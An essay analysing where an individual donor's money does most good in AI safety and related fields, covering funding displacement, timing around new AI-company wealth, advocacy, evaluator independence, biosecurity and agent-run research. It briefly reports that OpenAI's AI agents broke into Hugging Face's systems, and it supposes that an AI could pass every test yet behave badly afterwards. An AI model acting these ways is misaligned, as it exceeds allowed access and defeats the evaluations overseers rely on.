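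More grantmakers will not help if there are too few good projects. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* argues that the new money will need new and much larger projects, and the people who could lead them often have other options. Coefficient, for example, gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, because both had other job offers.

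If a funder already has more money than it can spend, the engineer adds little by giving it another $120,000. She adds more if she finds and investigates a project herself, because she then supplies some of the scarce labour as well as money.

But she needs to know why nobody has funded the project already. Suppose one in five projects is excellent, and professional funders accept 80% of the excellent ones and 20% of the others. Then only about 6% of the projects they reject are excellent. A project they never had time to look at still has a 20% chance of being excellent. So she should ask applicants whether other funders turned them down, and why.

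### When one donation replaces another

Funding displacement happens when one donor's gift causes another donor to give less to the same recipient. Suppose an institute needs $1 million a year and a foundation has promised to cover whatever the institute cannot raise elsewhere. If the engineer gives $120,000, the foundation gives $880,000 instead of $1 million. The institute's budget is still $1 million, and the foundation has an extra $120,000 for something else.

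Let d be the share of her gift that the foundation withdraws, and let b be the value of the foundation's next-best use of a dollar, compared with a dollar at the institute. Each dollar she gives is then worth

(1 − d) + d × b.

| What the foundation does | d | b | What her $120,000 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her gift | 0 | Any value | $120,000 |
| Withdraws half of it, and spends that half as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | $90,000 |
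| Withdraws all of it, and spends that half as well | 1 | 0.5 | $60,000 |
| Withdraws all of it, and finds no other use | 1 | 0 | $0 |

The shortage of grantmakers makes the last row more plausible, at least for a year or two. If the foundation eventually finds a good use for the money, her gift will do some good, but later and on a project she did not choose.

A donation that displaces a foundation's money does no harm if the foundation's other projects are just as good. A donation can also attract other funding instead of replacing it. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, welcomes donations of any size from individuals because they show broader support, according to *ai policy 501 c 4 recommendations for individual donors*.

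The engineer can ask the institute how its main funder would respond to her donation. She could also wait to give until the foundation has set this year's grant, though the foundation may take her gift into account next year.

### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who had left Google to work on detecting pandemics, was deciding whether to donate some of his savings on top of the half of his income he usually gave. He expected Anthropic's employees to donate large sums within a few years and thought his own money would do more good before then.

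In his example, a charity receives $1 million from other donors this year and will receive $10 million from them next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives half each year, his first $100,000 adds about 10% to the charity's income and his second adds only 1%. If value grows with the logarithm of each year's spending, giving all $200,000 now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting it and nine times as much as giving it all next year.

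Kaufman also thought early donations could help charities grow enough to use the later money well. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Some readers of Kaufman's argument warned that the money might never come, and one saw a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. Another commenter, discussing the expected listing later, recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX was funding the field, then had to compete for much less money after it collapsed. Anthropic has since listed, which answers part of this objection. Transformer reports that Kaufman believes nobody would reclaim donations made by employees who had earned their shares legitimately, even if the industry crashed. But a crash would still reduce what those employees could give afterwards.

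Kaufman acknowledged that the new donors might not share his priorities. If they don't fund the projects the engineer prefers, those projects will need her money as much in 2028 as they do now.

Another reply was that large funders should already have moved money from later years to the present. If Coefficient expects each dollar to do less good next year, it should spend more now until a dollar does equal good in either year. The engineer would then gain nothing by giving sooner. Berger says Coefficient is trying to spend faster. The shortage of grantmakers limits how much faster it can spend, and Kaufman's argument probably still holds for projects that large funders overlook.

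The new money can also weaken the case for waiting until a better group appears. When a three-year delay made a donation 20% less useful, waiting was worth 1.6 units of good, compared with one unit for giving now. If other donors give so much to the field in the meantime that the donation becomes 80% less useful, waiting is worth only 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 units.

Donors may still have plenty of time to give early. Most Anthropic employees' shares stay locked until spring, and many employees may then use donor-advised funds, which have no legal deadline for passing money on to charities. Berger believes such funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich accepts an average of 15–20% but says some people leave their money there for a lifetime.

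Kaufman's argument supports donations from people who already have savings, but it weakens the case for starting a career in order to donate, because an engineer who joins the trading firm now will make most of her donations after the new money arrives.

### What large donors leave unfunded

An independent donor may be most useful where large funders cannot or will not give, such as first grants to new researchers, which large funders have little time to assess. A grantmaker who directs $30 million in 220 working days has to commit about $136,000 a day, which leaves an hour and a half to assess a request for $25,000. If the engineer knows the applicant's work well, she may judge it better than a busy grantmaker could. If she does not, she is likely to receive requests that better-informed people have refused, and the fund that succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund may choose better. A new researcher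 also needs a supervisor, which the engineer's grant does not provide.

American law makes political advocacy harder for large funders. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but their donors get no tax deduction, and the law severely restricts how private foundations can pay for lobbying. Anthropic has also said its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

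The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group spent $310,000, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. But the lobbying figures exaggerate the gap because they compare a whole industry with one group. The AI company Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

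The tax rules also make advocacy more expensive. If a deduction saves the engineer 30 cents per dollar donated, giving $120,000 to a charity costs her as much as giving $84,000 to a lobbying group. Each dollar given to the lobbying group then has to do about 1.4 times as much good to match the charity.

Choosing a good advocacy group is also hard. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blamed the closure of one such group, CAIP, on funders' preference for research but also on the group's own mistakes, such as poor hiring. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants they saw as harmful, including grants for advocacy that provoked a political backlash, which is a particular danger here.

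### Independence from AI companies

Donors with no ties to the AI industry have an advantage in funding the groups that check AI companies' safety. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from those companies' employees.

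Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews by organizations with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. A reviewer might then soften its findings to keep its donors, or the public might suspect it of doing so.

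Money that comes through a grantmaker can have the same problem. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. OpenAI brought in two groups after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of them, Redwood Research, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit from it.

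A company can reduce the problem by giving up control over its donations. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, which kept choosing recipients through its existing process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Recipients who hope for another donation may still avoid offending the donor.

The engineer could give to METR without creating any of these conflicts if she worked at the trading firm and not at an AI company. But METR is well known, so other independent donors are likely to think of giving to it too. Todd also described a shortage of engineers at METR, which suggests that it might rather hire her than take her money.

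Critics who want to stop or slow AI development may have even less access to the new money. Transformer expects groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little from sales of Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. A funder could also refuse because it thinks a campaign will fail or do harm, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

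### Risks other than AI

The money from AI companies may leave other existential risks relatively neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors give around $1 billion a year to biosecurity, but says only a small fraction goes to preventing pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe.

Suppose that fraction is a tenth, or $100 million a year. Toby Ord estimates the risk at 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. If doubling either field's budget would remove the same share of its risk, the next dollar does three times as much good in biosecurity, which spends a tenth as much as AI safety on a risk about a third as large.

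This advantage may not last. The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay for early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. If it and other donors added $200 million a year, the next dollar would do equal good in both fields. Work on nuclear risk is less likely to attract AI companies' money, and it lost a large donor when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. But it is still hard to say what a donation would do to lower that risk.

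### Research without researchers

AI agents might let donors fund research even when there are too few people to do it. For example, a donor could pay for agents to make a small AI model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). If a test can measure sycophancy, the agents can try an idea, check the score and try again.

Many of the dangers that worry donors have no such score. An AI that behaved well in every test but badly afterwards would look like a success. Methods that work on small models may also fail on much larger ones.

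Without a reliable score, somebody has to check the work. Suppose a run of automated research costs $1,000, and an expert who costs $600 a day needs two days to check the result. Each checked result then costs $2,200, so the engineer's $120,000 pays for about 54 of them. If the agents became free, the same money would pay for only 100, because the expert would still cost $1,200 per result. If a computer could score the results reliably at almost no cost, as in the sycophancy example, her money would pay for about 120, even if each run still cost $1,000.

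Outside donors are also poorly placed to fund this kind of research. They usually have to pay AI companies to use the agents, so part of each donation becomes revenue for the firms whose products worry them. The companies have stronger unreleased models, can run the same experiments more cheaply, and may do so whether or not anyone donates. The engineer's money would probably achieve more if it paid people to turn a vaguely understood danger into a test that agents could work on.
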